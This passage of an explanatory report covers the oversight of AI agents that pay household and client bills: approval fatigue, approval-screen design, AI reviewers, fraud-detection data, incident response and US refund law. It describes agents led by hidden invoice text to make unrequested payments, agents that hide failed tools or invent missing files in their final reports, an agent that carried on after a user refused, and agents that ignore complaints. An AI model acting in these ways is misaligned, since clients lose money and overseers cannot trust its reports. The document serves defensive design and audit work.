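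A reviewer who approves one payment a minute will have approved more than 50 before the end of the first hour. If the rates Anthropic published for programming commands also applied to payments, people reviewing all 100,000 payments would stop about three of 20 diverted ones, or one at the tired reviewers' rate. Many people find programming commands harder to read than bills, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing approval requests with its own automated check.

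*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) covers decisions closer to household money. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each and blocked 59.6% of those seven. Twelve of the 34 approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

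Some participants may have approved the charge deliberately because they liked the idea of insurance. But when a client approves the $12 after barely reading the request, later checks become harder, because the checker will find a record of consent and count the charge as agreed.

In the same study, 35 participants set their own rules in advance for four kinds of action, including spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because people approved them when asked. Yan could not isolate the reason, and added some of these participants after the random assignment had ended. Even so, the result suggests that the several rules in the sample mandate that tell the custodian to ask the client are weaker than those that make it reject the order outright.

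The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% may partly reflect how common the bad requests were. Seven of the 18 requests Yan's participants saw were bad, while the programming testers saw only one bad request in a whole session. At the example firm, one payment in 5,000 would be diverted (20 in 100,000), so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

People are also poor judges of their own attention. In interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that their supervision often lapsed without their noticing. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether people noticed when an attacker had turned their agent against them. Beforehand, 97.0% of participants said they trusted agents to do tasks correctly and 75.9% said they checked the work. In the medical task, which they rated the riskiest, they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks.

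Too many approval requests can lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a provider shouldn't take one as a sign that it can stop asking.

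The example firm can measure how often its reviewers catch bad payments by adding test requests to their queue, such as an invoice with the wrong account number. The gateway must block these payments even if a reviewer approves them. If the reviewers stop 12 of 20 test requests in one month, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the firm should combine several months of results.

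### What the approval request should show

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only the last step has little reason to refuse.

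The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
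| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence on their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fall from 55.0% to 24.2% is much larger than the difference between the last two screens, which could be due to chance. People who saw more information also refused more legitimate requests. If reviewers at the example firm refused 14% of legitimate payments to new recipients, about 280 bills a month would be paid late. The real figure would probably be lower, because the volunteers had grown used to half the requests being bad.

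For a plumber's bill, the screen could show the client's message, "Pay this invoice", followed by the warning "This would be the second $400 payment for the same invoice." The agent should not write this warning; the custodian's ledger and the gateway's log contain all the information needed for it.

Clients may also pay more attention to a plan than to a series of individual requests. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual requests. That doesn't prove users were better at spotting danger in plans, since people also reject plans they dislike. The example firm could still try sending each client one monthly list of ten bills, with new recipients and changed amounts at the top.

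If a reviewer approves a list of payments, the custodian would have to reject any payment that differs from it, because an agent can depart from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

A client's refusal also needs enforcing. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another method. If a client refuses a $400 payment, the custodian should attach the refusal to the invoice and the recipient, so that any new request to pay the same bill shows the earlier refusal.

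### When the agent explains itself

Asking the agent why it made a payment is quick, but its answer may not match what happened. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed, for example because a tool was disabled or a requested file didn't exist. Nobody asked the agents to lie or threatened them. The researchers then compared each agent's final report with what had happened.

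The table shows how often the agents hid the problem. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are successive models from OpenAI.

| What went wrong | How the agent hid it | Average of 11 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading a file was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answered without saying so | 76.4% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
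| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | Did not report that it was missing | 60.7% | 42.5% | 0% |

In the two download tasks, agents also invented the missing file and passed it off as real in 22.3% and 45.0% of cases. The researchers judged this leniently, counting an agent as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the content was made up.

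All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. GPT-5 judged the answers, including its own. "Deception" means only that the final report claimed more success than the agent had achieved. Guo and colleagues suggest this can happen without any plan to deceive, because developers train models to give complete, helpful-looking answers, and a model may treat an error message as a minor obstacle.

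An agent that pays bills could fail in the same way. If it can't open this month's electricity bill, it might pay last month's amount and report that it has "paid the invoice", giving the client no reason to look further.

Telling agents not to guess and to report any problem helped, but not enough. In three models tested with this instruction, the rate of hidden problems fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Removing a required answer format also lowered the rate, from 88–95% to 48–73%. If the example firm makes its agent choose a reason for each payment from a fixed list, the list should therefore include "could not confirm". The researchers did not test that option, so the firm would have to check that the agent uses it.

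Another reason for caution about an agent's explanation is that the agent typically writes it after making the decision, and a supervisor usually can't see the reasoning behind that decision (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*).

The checker should treat an explanation as a lead, and look for the same fact in an independent record.

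| The agent's explanation | Where the checker looks |
|---|---|
| "The client approved the charge" | The approval in the custodian's records |
| "The contract allows the fee" | The client's copy of the contract |
| "The first payment failed, so I sent it again" | The custodian's list of debits |
| "The supplier raised its price" | The supplier's published prices |

If the custodian has no record of an approval, the checker should treat the charge as unapproved, however reasonable the agent's explanation sounds. A false explanation justifies checking the agent's other payments from the same period, but it does not show that someone stole the money, because the agent may have paid the right bill and then invented a reason.

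### A second AI model as reviewer

A second AI model could review all 100,000 payments without tiring. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and performed no worse in longer sessions.

The reviewer needs the mandate, the client's exact message, the order as the gateway recorded it, and the custodian's list of earlier payments. If it has only the agent's summary, it can check whether the agent's account is plausible but not whether it is true. The reviewer should also run on a different model from the agent, as in reconciliation.

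Software can detect many violations by checking an agent's recorded actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to create each new file, without reading the agent's account of its work. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 5.0% of test runs, down from 43.3%.

An AI reviewer can also refer doubtful actions to a person, but the person may approve them anyway. Yan had a model screen the same 18 actions for another group of 44 participants. It approved eight and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that the user had not requested. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time.

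The other three actions the model sent on were among the 11 legitimate ones. If a reviewer at the example firm questioned the same share of payments, people would have to check about 27,000 a month, which would take 450 hours. Eighteen invented actions are too few to predict the real number, so the firm should measure it on past payments first.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, because its automated check can miss dangerous actions. For client money, the custodian should keep its caps and approved recipients in place even when an AI reviews the agent's actions.

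### What American regulators expect

In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) gives brokers in the United States a list of points to consider about AI agents. It warns that agents may act without a person's approval, or go beyond what the user intended or had authority to permit, and that their many reasoning steps can make an outcome hard to trace. Sheppard Mullin explains in *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) that this difficulty complicates any review after an incident.

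FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI could log their prompts and the model's answers, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check the output for errors. For agents, it asks firms to consider where a person should be involved, how to track the agent's actions, and how to restrict them. A firm that uses AI to supervise its business may also need to consider how accurate and reliable that AI is. This would apply to a second model that reviews the agent.

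The report creates no new legal requirements, but FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses. One of them requires brokers to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes supervision, clear limits and good logs as emerging baseline expectations, even without formal rule changes. A provider that is not a broker may fall outside FINRA's rules, but the same kind of logs would help it investigate a loss.

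The SEC said on 23 October 2026 that its examiners would check whether firms' AI controls match what the firms have told investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. The examiners will also look at how advisers calculate fees and expenses. If the example firm advertised that "a person reviews every new payee", it should be able to show examiners who approved each payee, when, and what the reviewer saw.

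### Retesting after an update

A new model can be more honest than an older one in one task and less honest in another. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 was more honest than GPT-4.1 about a missing file, but less honest about a broken file-reading tool. Each result is based on about 40 cases, and chance is unlikely to explain either difference. A provider that tested only for missing files would have expected the newer model to be safer overall.

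Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms test AI before they deploy it and again as models or uses change. The example firm would therefore retest its agent after a new model version, a change to the agent's instructions or performance target, or a connection to a new payment service. The AI reviewer also needs testing before deployment and after changes. When Anthropic compared its automated check with OpenAI's, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results.

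The firm can retest in five steps:

1. Keep a fixed set of test cases, including ordinary bills, duplicate invoices, hidden instructions, broken tools and fees that the contract does not allow.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same cases, with a simulated custodian so that no real money moves.
3. Compare the recorded payments, not the agents' reports, and look at each type of case separately.
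4. Add some new cases each time, in case developers have tuned the agent to the old ones.
5. Give the new version to 100 clients first, and keep the old one ready.

Passing every test still leaves room for failures. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent cases that resemble its real work, the highest failure rate that would still be reasonably consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about:

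highest likely failure rate = 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean cases, the true rate of bad payments could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 a month at the example firm. Ruling out a rate above ten a month would take about 30,000 clean cases. Software can run that many, but writing cases as varied as real clients' bills is much harder.

The trial with 100 clients helps because it uses real bills. Those clients make about 1,000 payments a month, so a version that gets 1% of payments wrong would make about ten bad payments in the first month, compared with 1,000 if every client had it. The checker should review all new recipients and fees in the trial group before the firm extends the update to other clients.

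## How diversions come to light in practice, and how long it takes

There is no confirmed case of an AI agent skimming client money, so there are no figures on how long such a scheme would last. The nearest evidence concerns employees who steal from their employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has published studies of such cases since 1996. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the median loss was $104,000.

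### How 2,402 frauds came to light

The table leaves out a few rarer routes, such as confessions and calls from the police.

| What exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| A tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 months |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% | 8 months |
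| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Tips from employees therefore exposed about a quarter of all the frauds, and tips from customers and suppliers together exposed about one in seven.

Automated monitoring found few frauds, but it found them fairly early. A lack of software doesn't explain the small share, since ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) found that 82% of organisations use some kind of data analysis against fraud, and roughly half use the most common kinds, which look for unusual transactions or apply automatic warning rules. Some respondents may have credited internal audit with a case that began with an automated alert.

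Longer frauds cost more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months, $100,000 for those lasting seven to twelve months, $250,000 for those in their third year, and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. A third of the frauds ended within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years.

Part of that increase reflects who committed the fraud. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, while those by ordinary employees lasted 8 months and cost $50,000. Owners and executives also took more each month, so their frauds would still cost more than ordinary employees' even if they were caught as quickly.

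ACFE also found that frauds lasted 8 months in organisations that ran surprise audits and 16 months in those that did not. They lasted 11 months in organisations with a formal channel for reporting fraud and 17 months in those without one. Organisations that run surprise audits are probably careful in other ways too, so the audits may explain only part of the gap.

### What the study leaves out

The figures come from an online survey in which ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest employee fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. A theft that software stopped on its first day would rarely be an investigator's largest case, so the survey probably understates how much automated checks catch.

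The victims were also employers, not clients. An employer loses money when an employee steals, so its managers and auditors want to find the theft. A provider gains when it overcharges its clients, so its managers have less reason to look for overcharges.

The study also excludes every fraud that nobody detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how large the undetected share can be in a different kind of fraud, misreporting by large American companies. It used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed companies, had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors began to examine them more closely.

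The researchers compared how often misconduct that had started before the collapse came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies. If both groups had misbehaved equally often, the gap shows how much ordinary scrutiny misses. They estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share may be lower, because even the extra scrutiny would not have found everything.

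That estimate concerns alleged misreporting from around 2000, so it is weak evidence of how often employees or AI agents escape detection. But it does show why 12 months can't be assumed to be how long a typical fraud lasts. If only a third of employee frauds ever came to light, the typical one would never be detected.

### Human thieves and AI agents

In 84% of the ACFE cases, the human thief had shown at least one of the warning signs on the survey's list. The most common were living beyond their means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%). These signs are weaker evidence of theft than the figures suggest, because many honest employees also have money trouble and the survey did not count those employees.

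An AI agent won't show signs such as living beyond its means, but an employee who receives the diverted money through a payee account may. Another sign, an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer (17% of cases), has a rough equivalent in the ledger. If the agent uses the same small plumbing firm for 300 unrelated clients, the checker can count those payments and ask why.

An agent also has no colleagues who might notice something odd and report it, but people still set it up. If the provider adds a $20 support plan to every account, several engineers and product managers will know, and any of them could report it outside their team.

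ACFE recommends training staff to recognise fraud and says that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed it. It bases this on the finding that 71% of the employees who gave tips had received training and 29% had not. However, 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so trained people gave only slightly more tips than their numbers would predict. Training may still help, but this comparison is weak evidence that it does.

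Compulsory holidays work because a thief who has to hide missing money every day cannot do so while away. Frauds lasted 8 months at organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays, against 12 months elsewhere. A provider could apply the same idea to an AI agent by giving a copy of one week's bills to a different model, with a simulated custodian, and comparing its payments with the agent's. A person should check any bill for which the payments differ.

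Some checks are much easier with an agent than with a human employee. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026), most current audits rely on samples, although software can now analyse every transaction. The example firm can recalculate every fee and log every order. It can also replay the agent's decisions, which is not possible with a human bookkeeper.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) defines a replay as running the agent again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the stored records. Suppose a checker wants to know why the agent paid a plumber $400 on 31 March. In the replay, the agent should receive the same invoice, balance and instructions it had that day. If the plumber has since corrected the invoice and the agent downloads it again, the agent may pay a different sum, and that result would not explain the original payment.

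The checker also has to decide what to compare. Two runs might both pay $400 when only one of them looked up the approved recipients first, and comparing only the payments would miss that difference. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so one replay is weak evidence. The checker should run several, which requires that the original model version still be available.

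Replay depends on well-kept records. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records of AI agents developing trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find specific evidence in each record.

| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files sorted by stage of work, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, unsorted | 43.2% | None |
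| Only the final files | 27.6% | None |

These replays used the model's saved proposal instead of running the model again, so they could show whether the software had authorised the proposal correctly, but not why the model had made it. The result is another reason to give all the records of a payment the same transaction number.

People also remain useful for finding problems. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) is a practitioner account of using agents to check the identity of new customers for a consumer credit product. The practitioners found two of the problems they describe through internal audit or by observing the working system, not through deliberate attacks on it.

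The last difference is that an agent can divert money much faster than an employee. The employee frauds cost a median of $9,400 for each month they continued. A fault in the example firm's agent could take $20 million in a day, even with a $2,000 daily cap on each account. A provider that took 12 months to notice such a fault would have lost its clients by then.

### Complaints that bypass the agent

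Clients and payees can still complain about an AI agent, and their complaints may be the only warning of a loss that no software checks for. Drivers' complaints, not the standard inspection, exposed the altered fuel pumps in Los Angeles. But an agent can ignore complaints sent to its own chat window or to an inbox it manages, as some models ignored refund requests in the vending-machine simulation.

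A channel that avoids this could work as follows.

1. The custodian prints the contact details on each client's statement and in the reference line of each payment, so that a supplier who receives the wrong sum sees them too.
2. The client or supplier can use a web form, email or telephone. In the ACFE study, 46% of the people who used a formal channel chose a web form, 34% email and 23% a telephone hotline, with some using more than one.
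3. A person outside the team that runs the agent reads the complaint. The agent cannot see, answer or close it.
4. The system gives the complaint a number and sends a copy to the checker.
5. Before closing it, the checker searches all accounts for the same charge or recipient.
6. The reply goes to a phone number or address that the agent cannot use.

A busy firm is most likely to skip the fifth step. Suppose the agent raises the fee by two basis points, which costs each client about 83 cents a month, and ten of the firm's 10,000 clients complain. Refunding those ten costs the firm about $8 and satisfies them, but the other 9,990 keep overpaying by about $8,300 a month in total.

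Even a low rate of complaints can expose a scheme quickly. In the card scheme that the FTC stopped, cardholders disputed about 6% of the charges. If clients noticed 20 diverted payments at the same rate, the chance of at least one complaint in the first month would be:

1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

The real chance could be higher for payments of $200, since the card charges were $10 or less. It could also be lower, because people who hand their bills to an agent may stop reading statements.

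### What a slow check costs

The loss from a steady scheme is simple to estimate:

loss = amount diverted per month × detection delay in months

The table applies this to five schemes at the example firm. For the regular checks, it shows the worst case, in which the scheme starts just after the previous check.

| Scheme | Loss per month | Faster check | Loss by then | Slower check | Loss by then |
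|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 0.52% instead of 0.50% | $8,333 | Monthly recalculation | $8,333 | Yearly audit | $100,000 |
| 20 diverted payments of $200 | $4,000 | Daily matching of recipients | Usually $200 | Monthly sample of 300 payments, about 17 months on average | About $69,000 |
| Every entry rounded down | $5,000 | Nightly recalculation | $167 | Yearly recalculation | $60,000 |
| Trades that cost 5 basis points too much | $20,000 | Monthly test of all clients' trades | $20,000 | One client's own trades, about 26 years | About $6.2 million |
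| $7,500 of each client's cash earning 0.1% instead of 3.3% | $200,000 | Monthly comparison of interest rates | $200,000 | Yearly review | $2.4 million |

The 17 months in the second row is an average. In one case out of 20, the monthly sample would miss the scheme for more than four years, by which time the clients would have lost about $200,000. Daily matching finds the first payment the next morning, as long as the thief's account is not on the approved list.

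The most costly scheme is leaving clients' cash idle, which loses them 50 times as much each month as the diverted payments do. Because no money has been withdrawn, a provider could easily leave interest rates to a yearly review.

More frequent checks are not always better. The example firm charges its fee once a month, so recalculating the fee daily would find an overcharge no sooner than recalculating it monthly. The trade test may need a month of data, and running it every day would mostly produce false alarms.

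### A schedule for the example firm

Based on the table, it seems reasonable to do comparisons that software can run easily every day, and to check fees whenever the firm charges them. Checks that need a person's judgement, such as whether two funds are comparable, can wait until the end of the quarter.

| How often | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Every day, including weekends | Match all recipients with the approved account numbers, reconcile the three records and recalculate the rounding | Checker |
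| Every day, including weekends | Read new complaints and search for similar charges | Complaints officer, with the checker |
| Every month | Recalculate every fee, compare interest rates on cash, test trade prices and update the running totals | Checker |
| Every month | Examine a random sample of 300 payments and their invoices | A reviewer who cannot make payments |
| Every quarter | Look for cheaper products and excessive trading, and replay a sample of decisions | Head of compliance |
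| Every quarter | File a test complaint and time the response | Head of compliance |
| Every year, on an unannounced date | Confirm all accounts and balances with the custodian, and compare fees with clients' copies of their contracts | Outside accountant, who reports to the board |

The monthly sample stays on the list mainly to catch inflated bills from approved suppliers.

Each check needs one named owner, whose pay should not depend on the fees the firm collects. In 19% of the ACFE cases, the main weakness was that someone had overridden an existing control. Managers can do this more easily than junior staff, so the outside accountant should also ask whether the daily and monthly checks took place, and who cancelled any that did not.

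### A schedule for a household

A household with one agent managing $50,000 has no staff to review the agent's payments, but it also has far less to check. Ten payments a month fit on a single page.

| How often | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Read the bank's alerts about new recipients and large payments, on a phone the agent cannot use | The client |
| Every month | Go through the bank's own statement, and multiply the balance by 0.50% and divide by 12 | The client |
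| Every quarter | Compare the interest rate and fund charges with those elsewhere, and look for forgotten subscriptions | Another adult, preferably one who did not set up the agent |
| Every year | Review the mandate and the approved recipients, and ask the provider for a written list of its fees and commissions | Both of them |

The monthly check takes about fifteen minutes. If one $200 payment is diverted each month, the check limits the loss to $200, compared with $2,400 if the client reads the statements only once a year. Interest can wait for the quarterly check because idle cash costs one household $20 a month, compared with $200,000 across the example firm's clients. Someone who lives alone could ask a relative to do the quarterly check from copies of the bank's statements, without giving them access to the account.

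A household cannot usefully test trade prices or rounding from its own transactions alone. Before signing up, it should ask who tests these across all the provider's clients, how often, and whether clients can see the results.

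## Responding to a shortfall and deciding who bears the loss

When a check shows that money is missing, the provider has to stop further losses and repay its clients, usually before it knows the cause. Suppose the example firm's checker finds that 300 unrelated clients each paid a $20 "service charge" this month to a recently opened company. The firm could respond in this order.

1. Cancel the agent's right to make payments, and have a person or simple software pay the clients' essential bills.
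2. Copy the logs, inputs and model settings before anyone changes them.
3. Ask the custodian to recall the payments.
4. Trace the recipients.
5. Measure the loss across all clients, including those who have closed their accounts.
6. Repay the clients.
7. Notify clients, regulators, the insurer and the police.

Different people should start the first three steps within the same hour, because a thief can move the money on quickly.

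### Stopping the agent and saving the evidence

The custodian should cancel the agent's token and confirm the time in writing. If a client gave the agent a password, the client has to change it and remove any device the agent registered. Payments already in the queue may still go out, so the firm should ask the custodian for a list. In its online user agreement, Citi (2026) does not accept liability for failing to stop a recurring transfer if the customer asked less than three business days before the payment date.

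Stopping all payments could leave clients without electricity or behind on their rent. If one in ten of the firm's roughly 3,300 daily payments is essential, one person could approve them in about five and a half hours a day, at one minute each. That person should send money only to account numbers that the client approved before the trouble began, and compare each amount with earlier bills.

Before anyone fixes the fault, someone outside the team that runs the agent should copy the evidence, because a fix may destroy the best evidence of what caused it. The copies should include the gateway's log, the invoices and web pages as the agent received them, the agent's instructions and stored memory, the model version and settings, and the history of configuration changes. The firm should fingerprint the copies and ask the custodian and the model company to keep their own records, which they might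 otherwise delete on a schedule.

### Which payments can be reversed

The chance of recovering a payment depends mainly on how the agent sent it. The table gives the usual rules.

| Payment | Can the client or bank reverse it? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer through the ACH network | The sender's bank can try to reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient | Five banking days after settlement |
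| ACH debit that a company took from a consumer without permission | The client's bank can return it | 60 days after settlement |
| US wire | Only with the receiving bank's agreement, once that bank has accepted it | No right to a reversal |
| Instant payment, such as FedNow or the UK's Faster Payments | The sender's bank can only ask for the money back | No right to a reversal |
| US consumer's transfer abroad | The client can cancel if the recipient has not yet received the money | 30 minutes after paying |
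| Card payment | The client's bank can dispute it with the seller's bank | Often 120 days, depending on the card network and the reason |
| UK Direct Debit | The client's bank refunds a debit taken in error | No fixed limit |
| Euro direct debit | The client's bank refunds it | Eight weeks, or 13 months if the client never authorised it |
| Share trade | The exchange can cancel it if the price was clearly wrong | Usually 30 minutes to ask |
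| Cryptocurrency | No, though some issuers can freeze their own tokens | None |

An ACH reversal can fail if the recipient has emptied the account, even when there is a right to reverse the payment. The FBI can ask banks to freeze wired money, and is most likely to succeed in the first 72 hours. The provider can make recovery more likely by having the agent pay new recipients by card where possible, and use wires and instant payments only for recipients the client has already paid.

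A wrong account number can be costly even when the recipient's name is right. Citi's wire terms make the customer responsible if an incorrect number sends the money to the wrong account. British banks compare the name with the account number before most transfers, and banks in the euro area have had to do so since October 2025.

The outcome of a card dispute is also less certain when an agent made the purchase. Quick and colleagues explain that the protections in US law and card network rules generally exclude purchases by someone the client authorised to use the card. When a client wins a dispute over an online purchase, the seller usually bears the loss, which gives sellers a reason to block agents.

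### Tracing, measuring and repaying

The custodian can tell the firm which bank and account received the money, but the receiving bank will usually not name the account's owner without a court order or a police request. The firm can still compare the account number with its own records of suppliers, employees and sister companies. If the money went to another client by mistake, the firm should tell that client before correcting the entry.

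The first count of a loss is often too low. At the example firm, the first count is 300 charges of $20, or $6,000. Suppose the checker then searches every account, back to the first payment, for all company names that use the same bank account, and finds 1,240 charges.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1,240 charges of $20 | $24,800 |
| Less 40 charges that clients confirm they agreed to | −$800 |
| Lost interest at 3.3% for an average of four months | $264 |
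| Six overdraft fees of $35 that the charges caused | $210 |
| Owed to clients | $24,474 |

The firm should pay the full $24,474 from its own money without waiting for the recall. If the receiving bank later returns $9,000, the firm can keep it, which reduces its loss to $15,474. It should not require clients to give up further claims in exchange for a refund, since nobody yet knows the full cause. It should tell the custodian which clients it has repaid, so that those clients don't receive a second refund from the bank.

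The client's bank needs to be told about the loss early, because a client's legal protection can shrink with each week of delay. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a third party can give this notice on a client's behalf, though the bank may ask for proof that the third party is acting for the client. The example firm could therefore notify the custodian on behalf of every affected client at once.

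The firm should send clients a list of the charges, the amount repaid and a telephone number through a channel the agent cannot use. The message should not name a cause until the firm has evidence for it. If someone also obtained clients' personal data, separate deadlines may apply. American brokers and SEC-registered advisers generally have 30 days to tell the affected customers, and firms in the UK and EU generally have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator.

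### Telling the four causes apart

The $20 charge could have come from an agent pursuing a target, manipulation by an outsider, the provider's own design or a mistake. Investigators can compare the evidence with the traces each cause would normally leave.

| Cause | Who received the money? | Is there injected text in the inputs? | Did the configuration order the charge? | Does a rerun repeat it? |
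|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pursued a target | Often a genuine supplier | No | No, but it contains the target | Often, until the investigator removes the target |
| An outsider manipulated the agent | An account the outsider controls | Yes | No | Often, until the investigator removes the text |
| The provider designed it | The provider, a sister firm or a partner | No | Yes | Nearly always, until the investigator changes the setting |
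| A mistake | Anyone | No | Usually not | Sometimes |

The quickest check is who received the money, but this can be misleading. A thief might buy goods from a genuine shop, and a payment made by mistake might happen to go to the provider's sister firm.

An investigator looking for injected text has to search the original files, including white text, image descriptions and hidden fields, because an invoice may look normal when printed. The search should also cover the agent's stored memory, since the agent may have read the instruction weeks before it paid. If the custodian's ledger shows a debit but the gateway has no matching order, someone may have used stolen login details without involving the agent.

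A configuration setting that adds the support plan to every account explains the charge, but it does not prove that the provider meant to cheat, since an engineer might have copied the setting from another product. The change history shows who added the setting and who approved it. Emails and complaint records may show whether managers kept charging for the plan after learning that clients had not agreed to it.

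Reruns are most useful when the investigator changes one thing at a time. Suppose the agent pays the $20 in 17 of 20 reruns with the original invoice, but in only 1 of 20 after the investigator deletes the hidden text. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, so the text must have made the payment much more likely. The one remaining payment suggests that the agent sometimes misreads the invoice even without the hidden text.

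### What a rerun cannot prove

Only the records from the day of the original payment can show what happened that day, because rerunning the model shows only what it tends to do under the conditions the investigator recreated.

If the agent doesn't repeat the payment when the investigator reruns it, that is especially weak evidence, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If the agent makes a mistake once in 1,000 attempts, 20 reruns have about a 2% chance of reproducing it. At that rate, the example firm's agent would still make the mistake about 100 times a month. The reruns may also differ from the original conditions in some way the investigator missed.

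Even if a payment recurs in every rerun, that doesn't show what anyone intended, because the agent will add the support plan each time whether an engineer included it dishonestly or by accident. The agent's explanation during a rerun is a new answer, not a memory of the original decision. If the agent recognises that it is in a test, it may also behave differently from how it did with a client's money.

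Investigators should report how many times they reran the agent, what they changed and how often the payment recurred. A client's refund should not depend on the results.

### When an American bank has to refund a client

Repayment is simple if the provider accepts responsibility and can afford to pay. If not, or if the client connected an outside agent, the client may try to recover the money from the bank.

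In the United States, the main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, with its detailed rules, Regulation E. They cover electronic payments from accounts that people hold for personal or household purposes, but not from business accounts, and they generally exclude wires and share purchases. The scope of the wire exclusion is disputed. Gygi (2025) argues that the Act covers the parts of a wire process that are not themselves wires, and that courts should treat the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official view on this as binding.

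If a transfer was unauthorised, the client's maximum loss depends on how soon they tell the bank, according to Benton.

| When the client tells the bank | Someone lost or stole a card, password or other means of access | No means of access involved |
|---|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 | Nothing |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first bad transfer | $500 | Nothing |
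| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus transfers made after the 60 days | Transfers made after the 60 days |

If the client doesn't report a theft within 60 days of the statement that first shows it, the bank can charge them for transfers after that deadline only if it shows that earlier notice would have prevented them. Suppose a thief who has only the account number takes $200 on the 10th of each month, starting in January. The bank sends the first statement on 31 January, and the client complains on 15 June. The bank bears the $600 taken from January to March, but the client may lose the $600 taken from April to June. Skimming can therefore leave clients unprotected, because few people report a small charge within 60 days.

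When a client reports an error, even by telephone, the bank must investigate promptly and cannot wait for the client to send paperwork. If the bank finds an error, it has one business day to correct it. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the client authorised the transfer.

### What "unauthorised" means when the client gave the agent access

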